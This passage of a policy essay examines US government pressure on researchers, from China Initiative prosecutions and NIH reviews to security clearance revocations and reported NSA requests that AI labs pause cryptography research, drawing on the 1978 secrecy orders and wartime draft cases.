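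Prosecutors also won convictions. In December 2021 a jury found Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, guilty of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a couple linked to an Ohio children's hospital, were convicted of stealing trade secrets. Razdan (2026) reports in *‘Lack of moral character’* that they lost their American citizenship in 2026. The administration has said it will pursue such cases wherever the law allows, so naturalised scientists who are convicted may face the loss of their citizenship as well as a sentence.

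The couple's case is a reason to doubt the broadest criticism of the programme, that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, made this claim in *The China Initiative must end*. His argument that the results did not justify the cost is stronger.

### Gang Chen

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on 14 January 2021. Chen was born in China and had become a US citizen. He studied how heat moves through materials and hoped to develop a semiconductor that could turn the heat of car exhaust into electricity.

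A grand jury indicted him on two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement in a tax return. Each wire fraud count carried up to 20 years in prison. In *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts alleged that he had won a Department of Energy grant without disclosing that he advised Chinese government bodies and belonged to at least two Chinese talent programmes. Prosecutors also alleged that he had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT paid for his defence and said that the Shenzhen money supported an agreement between the two universities.

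The fraud charges depended on whether the omissions were material, meaning they could have influenced the decision to award the grant. A year after the arrest, prosecutors learned new information on this point from interviews with more government officials and concluded that they could no longer prove their case, according to *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* (Rollins, 2022). The court dismissed all the charges. Chen argued in an op-ed quoted by AIP that the prosecutors' theory could apply to thousands of professors who had not listed every routine activity abroad, which nobody had required them to do at the time.

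By then his research group at MIT had broken up and its postdoctoral researchers had moved to other groups. Colleagues invited him to join their funded projects, but he declined. In his first interview about the case, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried, he was unsure he would ever feel safe applying for government money again. He later told The Daily Northwestern (2025), "I have decided that's not worth the risk." He has also moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

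MIT paid Chen's lawyers, but he still lost a year to the case and no longer felt safe applying for another grant. The government lost as well, since one of the country's leading heat-transfer engineers no longer wants its funding. Nothing suggests that officials intended this, but their failed prosecution changed what he works on.

### The end of the programme and the attempt to revive it

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022, a month after prosecutors dropped the Chen case. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions. But he conceded that grouping cases under the name "China Initiative" had helped create a perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties, and that the grant-fraud cases could frighten scientists in general. He said his division would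 now supervise such cases closely and weigh the evidence of intent, materiality and harm to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges.

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to advance a spending package whose accompanying report instructed the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies. Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committees to oppose the instruction, and civil rights groups campaigned against it. Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026).

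Defence lawyers say the practice has returned without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who represented Chen, said in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (quoted in Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher sees the scientists who need a lawyer, so his impression may not reflect the whole country. He also said that most of the investigations had not led to charges, which leaves those scientists without a trial at which to be cleared.

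### Investigations outside the courts

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran a larger and quieter campaign. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and NIH staff contacted employers about individual scientists. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved at least 214 scientists, 90 percent of whom had received resources from China or worked there.

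NIH could not dismiss these scientists, but their universities could. Within about four years, 103 of the 246 scientists NIH had named in its letters, or 42 percent, had lost their jobs. Some had probably broken their university's own rules, so not every dismissal was due to NIH pressure. But a university with hundreds of millions of dollars in NIH grants has a strong reason not to defend one professor too stubbornly, so employers gave these scientists little protection from the agency.

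These reviews outlasted the China Initiative. In *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026) count allegations involving 721 scientists since 2017 and report that NIH had contacted an institution in 273 cases by June 2026. In a 2024 statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

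### Leaving the country

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were the most likely to consider leaving.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. The survey was voluntary and went out through professional associations and the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that people affected by the initiative were more likely to take part, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose and may have adjusted their answers to fit it. The most frightened people may also have chosen not to answer, which would bias the results in the other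 direction. Thinking about leaving also doesn't commit anyone to going, and 89 percent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

To measure actual departures, Xie and colleagues searched a database of scientific publications for authors with Chinese surnames who had published their first paper from an American institution and later listed only a foreign one. In the final version of the study, published in 2023 and summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the number leaving for any country rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures increased by 75 percent after the initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021.

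It is much harder to tell how many of them the initiative drove out. Departures had been rising for years as Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories, and the study has no comparison group of scientists whom the initiative left alone. The yearly figures in the 2022 version, which cover only moves to China, add up to 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They rose 49 percent in the three years before the initiative could have had much effect and 40 percent in the three years after. These figures show an existing trend continuing, with little sign of a break in 2018. Publication also lags behind a move, so some of the scientists who appear to have left in 2019 must have decided to leave before Sessions announced the initiative.

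The number who left is small next to the 61 percent who had considered going. In engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI, 298 scientists moved to China in 2021. Most stayed, and Sheehan and Zhuang found the same for Chinese-origin AI researchers. A single departure can still matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and machine learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and went on to lead an AI institute at Peking University.

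A researcher at a frontier lab might leave sooner than these professors did. A professor who emigrates gives up tenure, equipment and a group of students, while a well-known AI researcher may have several offers abroad or be able to transfer to her employer's London office. But she would also give up one of the best-paid jobs in the world and perhaps access to the largest computers. The surveys and publication counts cannot show which consideration would matter more, because Xie and colleagues excluded people in industry from the survey and their database omits anyone who does not publish.

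### Avoiding federal money and sensitive work

Of the respondents who had held federal grants, 45 percent said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of this group, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and about two thirds worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to want to avoid federal grants. These answers, like those about leaving, describe intentions, but two later studies measured what scientists did.

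*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the NIH investigations. It compared 35,140 senior scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors but none in China. It followed both groups from 2015 to 2021, treating 2019 as the first year in which the investigations could have an effect.

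This method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Citations fell for both groups because recent papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, they fell by 0.96 for scientists with Chinese collaborators and by 0.87 for the rest, a gap of 0.09, or roughly 9 percent. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimate the gap at about 10 percent. The number of medical and life-science papers fell by only about 2 percent, so scientists with Chinese collaborators wrote almost as much as before but were cited less. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the scientists' work got worse or others became reluctant to cite it.

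The pandemic is the main rival explanation for the gap. China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, which would have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than the comparison group. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and remained when Jia and colleagues excluded papers about COVID. It was also wider in fields that depended more on NIH money, which closed borders would not explain.

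The loss was no greater at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others, which suggests that direct punishment was not the main cause. Jia and colleagues' interviews with 12 scientists also support this. NIH had suspended funding for two of them, but others had decided not to start new projects with Chinese colleagues. Some felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, because any mistake in reporting the partnership might bring an investigation.

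Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, extended the comparison to engineering, computing and the physical sciences. They matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all worked in other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year, relative to the second. Scientists in the first group also moved further from their usual subjects, which Li and colleagues measured by how much the journals they cited differed from those they had cited in earlier papers.

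Scientists who lose a grant may have to change subject, so lost funding could explain the shift. Li and colleagues checked this by looking only at papers published before a scientist's first new grant, and the shift was already there. The funding figure is harder to interpret because it combines scientists who stopped applying, as Chen did, with those whose applications failed. A state that wants to know whether it is frightening scientists or only turning them down can't tell from the grant totals.

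Among scientists with Chinese co-authors, those who moved to new topics lost no significant amount of federal money overall compared with similar scientists without Chinese co-authors. But switching gave no significant protection to scientists of Asian descent or to those early in their careers, and in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics, it was associated with even larger losses.

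By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators had published nothing for three years, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group. The two groups had not differed before 2019. The effect is hard to interpret, because a computer scientist who joined a company that keeps its research secret would look the same in the data as one who became discouraged and retired.

Frontier-lab researchers could not copy most of this behaviour. They do not rely on federal grants that they could give up, and someone employed to train frontier models cannot easily switch to a harmless topic without changing jobs. They could still drop co-authors in China, turn down government projects or avoid roles that require vetting. The last two would matter most to officials who want the labs' help, and outsiders would find them hard to detect.

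### Keeping silent

None of these studies measured self-censorship, which would require knowing what people would otherwise have said. The closest evidence comes from the survey's question about why respondents felt unsafe. Thirty-seven percent chose the fear that the American or Chinese government might target their family, friends or collaborators over something they said or did, and 31 percent chose the fear that others might report them to one of the two governments. Both answers cover other conduct as well as speech, and neither separates the two governments, so they don't show how many scientists kept an opinion to themselves because of American officials. More respondents, 67 percent, chose government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, which people can fear even if they have nothing to say about politics.

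Some scientists became more outspoken. Chen criticised his prosecutors in public as soon as the case was over. More than 1,000 professors, researchers and other supporters joined the campaign against reviving the initiative, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). Many had probably never campaigned on anything before 2018. But professors with tenure and citizenship have less to fear from speaking out than an engineer on an H-1B who has seen what happened to Rümeysa Öztürk.

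Even a secure academic job does not always make a scientist willing to speak publicly. In August 2025, three and a half years after Olsen closed the programme, a Northwestern University professor told The Daily Northwestern that the investigations had had a "chilling effect". The professor would speak only anonymously, for fear of being investigated next.

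## Security clearances: Chris Krebs in 2025 and AI cryptography in 2026

Prosecutors in the China Initiative had to prove their charges, and several cases collapsed when they could not. The government can withdraw a security clearance without proving a charge in court. In April 2025, President Trump used a single memorandum to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and to suspend the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at a private company.

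A state can also start requiring clearances for work that did not need them before. In December 2026 news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was considering a clearance requirement for some mathematical research at AI companies. Until then the companies could assign that work to any employee.

### Krebs and SentinelOne

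Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American elections and infrastructure against hackers. Trump dismissed him in November 2020 after he publicly rejected claims that the presidential election had been rigged. By 2025 he ran intelligence and public policy at SentinelOne, a Californian cybersecurity company.

In the memorandum, signed on 9 April 2025, Trump called Krebs a "significant bad-faith actor" and counted his statements about the 2020 election among his offences. He told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs still held and ordered an investigation of his time in government. Although he accused none of Krebs's colleagues of anything, he also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, naming SentinelOne, until officials had reviewed whether those clearances served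 the national interest.

SentinelOne replied the next day that it would cooperate with the review, but it did not defend Krebs's record. It said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business.

Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum. He told colleagues that the decision was his alone and that he wanted to fight the president's action from outside the company. There is no evidence that SentinelOne pushed him out, but an employee in his position may leave without being asked. It would have been hard for him to represent the company in Washington while the president was having him investigated, and his colleagues' clearances were at risk as long as he stayed.

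Reuters asked 33 large firms with cybersecurity businesses and three industry groups about the memorandum, and only one of the 36 commented. Many companies avoid politics anyway, so fear explains at most part of the silence. But most of the firms sell to the government or hope to, and they had just seen a competitor's staff lose clearances over a colleague's opinions.

The direct damage to SentinelOne was small because few of its staff needed clearances. A defence contractor with thousands of cleared engineers could have lost most of its business.

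### How officials normally withdraw a clearance

An ordinary case starts when a security office learns something new about a cleared person, such as an arrest, a large debt or an unreported trip abroad. The agency can suspend the person's access immediately while it investigates. A suspension is not a final decision, so the person usually cannot appeal it, and it can last many months.

To revoke the clearance, the agency must base its case on the 13 SEAD-4 guidelines. These cover matters such as foreign ties, debts, drinking, drug use, crime and careless handling of secrets, but not disagreeing with the president about an election result. Each guideline lists facts that count against a person and facts that reduce the concern. For instance, a gambling debt counts less against someone who has kept to a repayment plan for two years.

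President Clinton's 1995 executive order, which reserves clearances for citizens, also sets out the procedure for denying or revoking them. The agency must explain its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security allows. The person may hire a lawyer, ask for the documents, reply in writing and appear in person. Someone who loses can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of defence contractors generally get a fuller hearing, before an administrative judge who issues a written decision.

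The agency head can skip this procedure by certifying that following it would endanger national security. A president can also change the procedure, because it comes from an executive order. Clinton included a clause that the order created no rights enforceable in court. Trump used none of these steps with Krebs.

An employer can help in such a case by paying for the lawyer and testifying to the person's character, but it can do more harm by dismissing her while the case is pending. A person needs a sponsor to hold a clearance, so the case normally ends without a decision if she is dismissed. She may then have to explain the unresolved accusation to her next employer.

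In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. One was Vinh Nguyen, a mathematician and a leading AI specialist at the NSA. He could not work there without a clearance, so he lost his job. The New York Times reported that the NSA's acting director had tried to protect him.

### Why courts seldom intervene

Courts have mostly declined to review clearance decisions since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

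The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not review the Navy's judgment of Egan. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, which outsiders are badly placed to make. He wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials should resolve doubts in favour of national security.

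That reasoning makes sense for the case before the Court. An official who refuses a clearance to a man with a drinking problem can be wrong without anyone finding out, because the man never gets the chance to betray a secret. A judge would have no better evidence than the official, and if the judge got it wrong, a secret might be lost for good.

But Blackmun was writing about a board's powers under a statute and did not have to decide what happens when an official revokes a clearance to punish speech. *Webster v. Doe*, decided four months later, involved a CIA employee who had lost his job after revealing that he was gay. The Court let him pursue his constitutional claims but held that a statute barred his other objections. Lower courts then disagreed about which challenges the two decisions allowed. Judges in Washington allowed some challenges to the methods officials used, and some suits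 against colleagues who had knowingly made false reports to security officials. Plaintiffs lost if they argued only that an official had misjudged them.

### The law firms and Mark Zaid

Trump's measures in 2025 gave judges a much clearer case of punishment. In executive orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, he had agencies suspend the clearances of everyone at each firm pending a review, as he did with SentinelOne. He also restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. He openly objected to the clients they had represented and the lawyers they had hired.

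All four firms sued, and in May and June 2025 four federal judges in Washington struck down the orders. Judge Beryl Howell, who later upheld the H-1B fee, heard the first case, brought by Perkins Coie. The government relied on *Egan*, but she replied, in essence, that no official had made a prediction about any particular lawyer, so there was no expert judgement for her to defer to. A judge does not need to know about espionage to decide whether the president may punish a whole firm for its clients.

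The government appealed. In March 2026 the Justice Department asked to drop the appeals and changed its mind a day later.

Another firm, Paul, Weiss, avoided litigation. Its promises to the administration included $40 million of free legal work for causes they shared, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm within a week of signing it. Eight more firms made agreements before he issued orders against them. The clearances were probably a minor part of the threat, since a big commercial firm has more to lose if clients are frightened away. But Paul, Weiss is a documented case of the government suspending people's clearances and lifting the suspension after their employer agreed to terms.

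Mark Zaid's case is closer to an individual researcher's. Zaid is a Washington lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. He needs a clearance to read the secret material in his clients' cases. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke access to classified information for 15 people, including Zaid, Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton. Zaid sued in May.

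On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali temporarily blocked the government from applying the memorandum to Zaid. He found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for representing people the administration disliked, and that it had denied him a fair process. Ali's order still allowed agencies to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance for an independent reason through the normal procedure. The government appealed this ruling too.

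Zaid and the law firms could prove retaliation because Trump had signed documents explaining it. But a security officer who wanted to get rid of an outspoken AI researcher could cite her brother's job in Shenzhen, send her a proper statement of reasons and give her a hearing. He would be making the kind of individual prediction that *Egan* protects. She would have little chance of showing that he started looking into her brother only after she criticised the government.

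### The reported pause in cryptography research

Few researchers at frontier labs have had reason to worry about this. The NSA's reported plans would change that for those working on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure.

The story became public on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate, widespread threat, but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays a claim by the security expert Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had told him P-256, a standard that much of the internet relies on, was "broken" in the cryptographic sense. This means that an attack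 works faster than it should, though it may still be too slow to use.

The companies have confirmed part of this. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause in research.

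Reports of the pause rely on unnamed sources. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI was holding back from possible breakthroughs in cryptography, and the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Reuters story of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Google had also paused and that its cryptography research had been more or less at a standstill since November. One of them said that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October.

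According to the same two sources, the NSA has proposed to the companies that people in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The companies would also have to limit how far their customers could use commercial models to look for weaknesses in algorithms. The NSA is also considering a requirement that it see important code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether the government intends these as binding rules, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

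Other accounts differ in the details. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms that the administration asked the labs to pause but says it is unclear whether all of them did. He says the private talks began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that their work was going much faster than expected. The labs had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, calls the request an order, and Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls it a directive that would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research. Reuters' sources described only a request and rules under consideration.

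On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to defend them against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The published parts of its statement did not mention clearances either. If the NSA had never asked for a pause, it could easily have said so. It may also believe that pausing one narrow field does not slow technology in general.

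The best on-the-record evidence for the pause comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". He did not confirm the pause, but his remarks suggest that OpenAI had heard from the government, since it would otherwise have had no reason to welcome the decision.

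### How the government could require clearances

Democracy Now! calls the NSA's legal authority for such restrictions unclear. A clearance rule presupposes classified information, but President Obama's 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The order lists cryptology among the subjects they may classify, but a proof that Anthropic's researchers find with the company's own model and computers does not belong to the government.

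Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. No comparable law covers cryptography. Reuters notes that the government often requires clearances for company employees who do sensitive work for it, but has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

The simplest route would be a contract under which a lab did its code-breaking research for the NSA. The results would then be information produced for the government, so the NSA could classify them and decide who was allowed to work on them. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the New York Times described something like this, with the agency wanting the labs to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. A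 researcher would have trouble challenging such an arrangement in court because her employer would have agreed to it.

The government could also use export law, as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic in June. A licence requirement would not need anyone's consent, but it would not cover green-card holders.

### Who would be shut out

| Researcher | Export order of June 2026 | Clearance requirement |
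|---|---|---|
| US citizen by birth | Not affected | Eligible, once sponsored and investigated |
| Naturalised citizen with parents in China | Not affected | Eligible, but the parents count against them |
| Green-card holder, of any nationality | Not affected | Not eligible for a clearance |
| British citizen on an O-1 | Employer needed a licence | Not eligible for a clearance |
| Non-citizen without a green card at a lab's office abroad | Employer needed a licence | Not eligible for a clearance |

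A clearance requirement would therefore exclude more of a lab's staff from the work it covered than the June order did. It would exclude an Indian cryptographer who had lived in California for 15 years, the last five with a green card, as well as a colleague who had arrived from Bangalore the month before.

The exception that allows some non-citizens limited access for one project would be almost useless here. The Pentagon's rules for contractors bar people with limited access from seeing top-secret material, intelligence information and communications security information. A new way to break a widely used code would probably fall into all three categories. The NSA could write different rules for AI labs, which might help British or Canadian researchers because their governments already share signals intelligence with Washington, but would almost certainly not help Chinese or Iranian researchers.

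Cryptography depends on foreigners more than most fields that governments try to keep secret. Two Belgians designed the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the American government uses to protect classified data. The post-quantum methods the NSA now wants adopted came largely from teams with European members. Adi Shamir, who co-invented the RSA cipher, is Israeli. None of these people could have done this work at an American company that reserved it for cleared staff.

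One of Reuters' sources raised the possibility that some non-American cryptographers at the labs might be barred from reading their own results once those were classified. They would still remember what they had found, so the government would have a strong interest in where they went next, as it did with Qian Xuesen. If they were on temporary visas, the government would also decide whether they could stay.

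Not all Americans would get clearances either. A company must first get its own clearance, which includes a review of its foreign owners. Investigating one employee for the top-secret level then usually takes months. Some mathematicians would fail, and others would refuse to apply, because people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing to the government before publishing it. An academic who took leave to work at a lab could still need permission to publish related papers twenty years later.

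Something similar may already be happening without clearances. Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher who has criticised the NSA's role, understands that the outside experts who know about the new weaknesses have promised to keep them secret. If they spoke, they could lose access to what may be the most important event in their field during their careers. The government can easily exclude an expert from a briefing, and the expert has no procedure for appealing.

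If lab staff came to need clearances, the government could use the same measures against them that it used against SentinelOne. A president who disliked what a lab's policy chief had said could suspend the whole cryptography team's clearances pending a review. SentinelOne could withstand this because fewer than ten people were affected and its main business did not depend on them. A lab could also survive without its cryptographers, but it would be in far more trouble if officials extended the clearance requirement to, say, everyone with access to an unreleased model.

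### The secrecy orders of 1978

The NSA has tried to control private cryptography research before. For decades after the Second World War, it had little competition. According to a keynote published by Signal, which makes the encrypted messaging app, academic cryptography was "starved" because the NSA and others claimed a right to control it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the RSA cipher the following year.

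In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that papers at an upcoming conference might break the law on arms exports. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers there. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman to present them himself, because a tenured professor could endure a long court case better than a student starting a career. Hellman did so, with the students standing beside him.

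In April 1978 the government used a stronger legal power, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, even those made with their own money. Anyone who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to two years. The government sent one secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and another to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Davida's university protested loudly, Nicolai went to the press, and the government lifted both orders within months.

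The NSA also tried to influence funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared that secrecy would come with it. After he complained publicly, the foundation agreed to pay.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for a compromise. In February 1981, a committee convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida sat on the committee and dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, others ignored the arrangement, and the academic field kept growing.

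The law was poorly suited to foreign researchers. In January 1987 the government imposed another secrecy order, this time on a method of proving one's identity that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already presented at conferences. It quickly withdrew the order, reportedly after the NSA itself intervened.

These attempts failed partly because the NSA was dealing with professors, who had tenure, universities that took pride in defending them, and work that needed only paper and a modest computer. In 2026 the people with the best tools for code-breaking work for three companies. Officials need to contact only those companies, which want government contracts, quick approval of new models and visas for their staff. A researcher who wanted to ignore the pause would have to defy her employer while using its computers. A voluntary request may therefore achieve more now than a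 legal order backed by the threat of prison did in 1978.

The labs have also given the NSA a better argument than it had then, because they have found ways to weaken codes that banks and hospitals use every day. Davida and Nicolai wanted to make codes stronger, which mainly hindered the NSA's own eavesdropping.

### Security and the researchers' objections

Much of the case for restrictions rests on how long it takes to replace weak cryptography. Companies have to replace it in millions of systems, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 for their own. If an attack leaked before then, criminals and foreign governments could use it against everyone who had not finished. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work, which the labs themselves are responsible for protecting. The NSA says foreign intelligence services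 are targeting the companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

This is a good argument for keeping finished attacks secret and limiting who can see them, but a weaker one for stopping the search. Defenders can replace a weak method only after someone discovers the weakness, and the December warning came from the kind of research that the labs have reportedly paused. A company can also restrict access to a file without requiring everyone in the field to be a citizen.

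Researchers most often object that other countries will carry on. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of the news agency's sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That figure describes models in general and may not hold for code-breaking. But researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, so a third lab with a slightly older model can probably do the same, and the Chinese government would have no reason to announce it.

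The lag can also support the NSA's case. If Chinese labs are three months behind, a pause now gives companies three months to fix their systems before anyone else finds the same weaknesses. But this argument holds only if the American research was likely to leak. Otherwise the pause does not slow China's progress, and Americans learn about the next weakness later.

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, doubts that the government can be relied on to protect cryptography. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while letting agencies obtain the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the proposal. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA had tried to undermine cryptographic protections, including by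 influencing an official standard for generating keys. The standards agency later withdrew that standard. Outsiders like Blaze would be less able to check the government's work if they needed its permission to begin their research.

The proposed "first look" makes this distrust worse, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A weakness in a code used worldwide helps the NSA break into foreign systems until someone repairs it. In this case the agency did warn the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies had expected. Researchers who want the public warned every time would prefer a rule with a deadline for disclosure, but the proposals Reuters described include no such rule.

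Opposition extends beyond civil libertarians. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. Even so, the labs' leaders have been careful in public. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, but did not criticise the NSA. Reuters reported researchers' frustration through anonymous sources. Many of these researchers would need the NSA's approval to continue their work if the rule took effect.

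## Wartime America: one physicist drafted, another nearly interned

The secrecy orders of 1978 could stop inventors from publishing but could not control where they worked. During the Second World War, the American government had that power too. It could draft almost any healthy young man out of a laboratory, or into one, and intern citizens of enemy countries without trial. The Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the atomic bomb, relied on many young men and several refugees from those countries. Army officers used the draft to remove one of its physicists, Rossi Lomanitz, and came close to interning another, Leo Szilard.

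### Deferments in a secret project

In 1942 a physicist of military age usually stayed out of the Army because his local draft board had agreed to defer him. The boards had quotas to fill, and officials at the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for war research, had to ask them to spare a man without explaining his work. Some boards suspected that the scientists were dodging their duty, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The draft and the bomb* (2012). A bare request did not satisfy these boards, so officials sometimes revealed more than they wanted to. They told a Selective Service director in Missouri that one man was a "cyclotron engineer" at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, working on one of the agency's most important projects.

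The problem got worse in late 1943, when draft boards began calling up fathers and men with occupational deferments. Oppenheimer, by then the director at Los Alamos, predicted disaster. The Army's project staff intervened, and *Scientists in uniform* reports that they had processed more than 60,000 deferment actions by the end of the war. The number of people deferred was smaller, since deferments ran for only a few months at a time and the total must include many renewals.

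The deferments needed constant official support, so the Army could remove a man by withdrawing that support, without dismissing or accusing him.

### Rossi Lomanitz

Lomanitz, a Texan who had finished his physics degree at 18, came to Berkeley in 1940 and became a student of Oppenheimer's. He worked at Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory on separating uranium isotopes with magnets. He was involved with the local Communist Party and helped organise a branch of a left-wing union for scientists and technicians. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Giovanni Rossi Lomanitz* states that he was never offered a position on the Manhattan Project. This seems to conflict with the charges the Atomic Energy Commission drew up against Oppenheimer in December 1953, which allege that Oppenheimer urged Lomanitz to join the project and told him he would have to give up politics.

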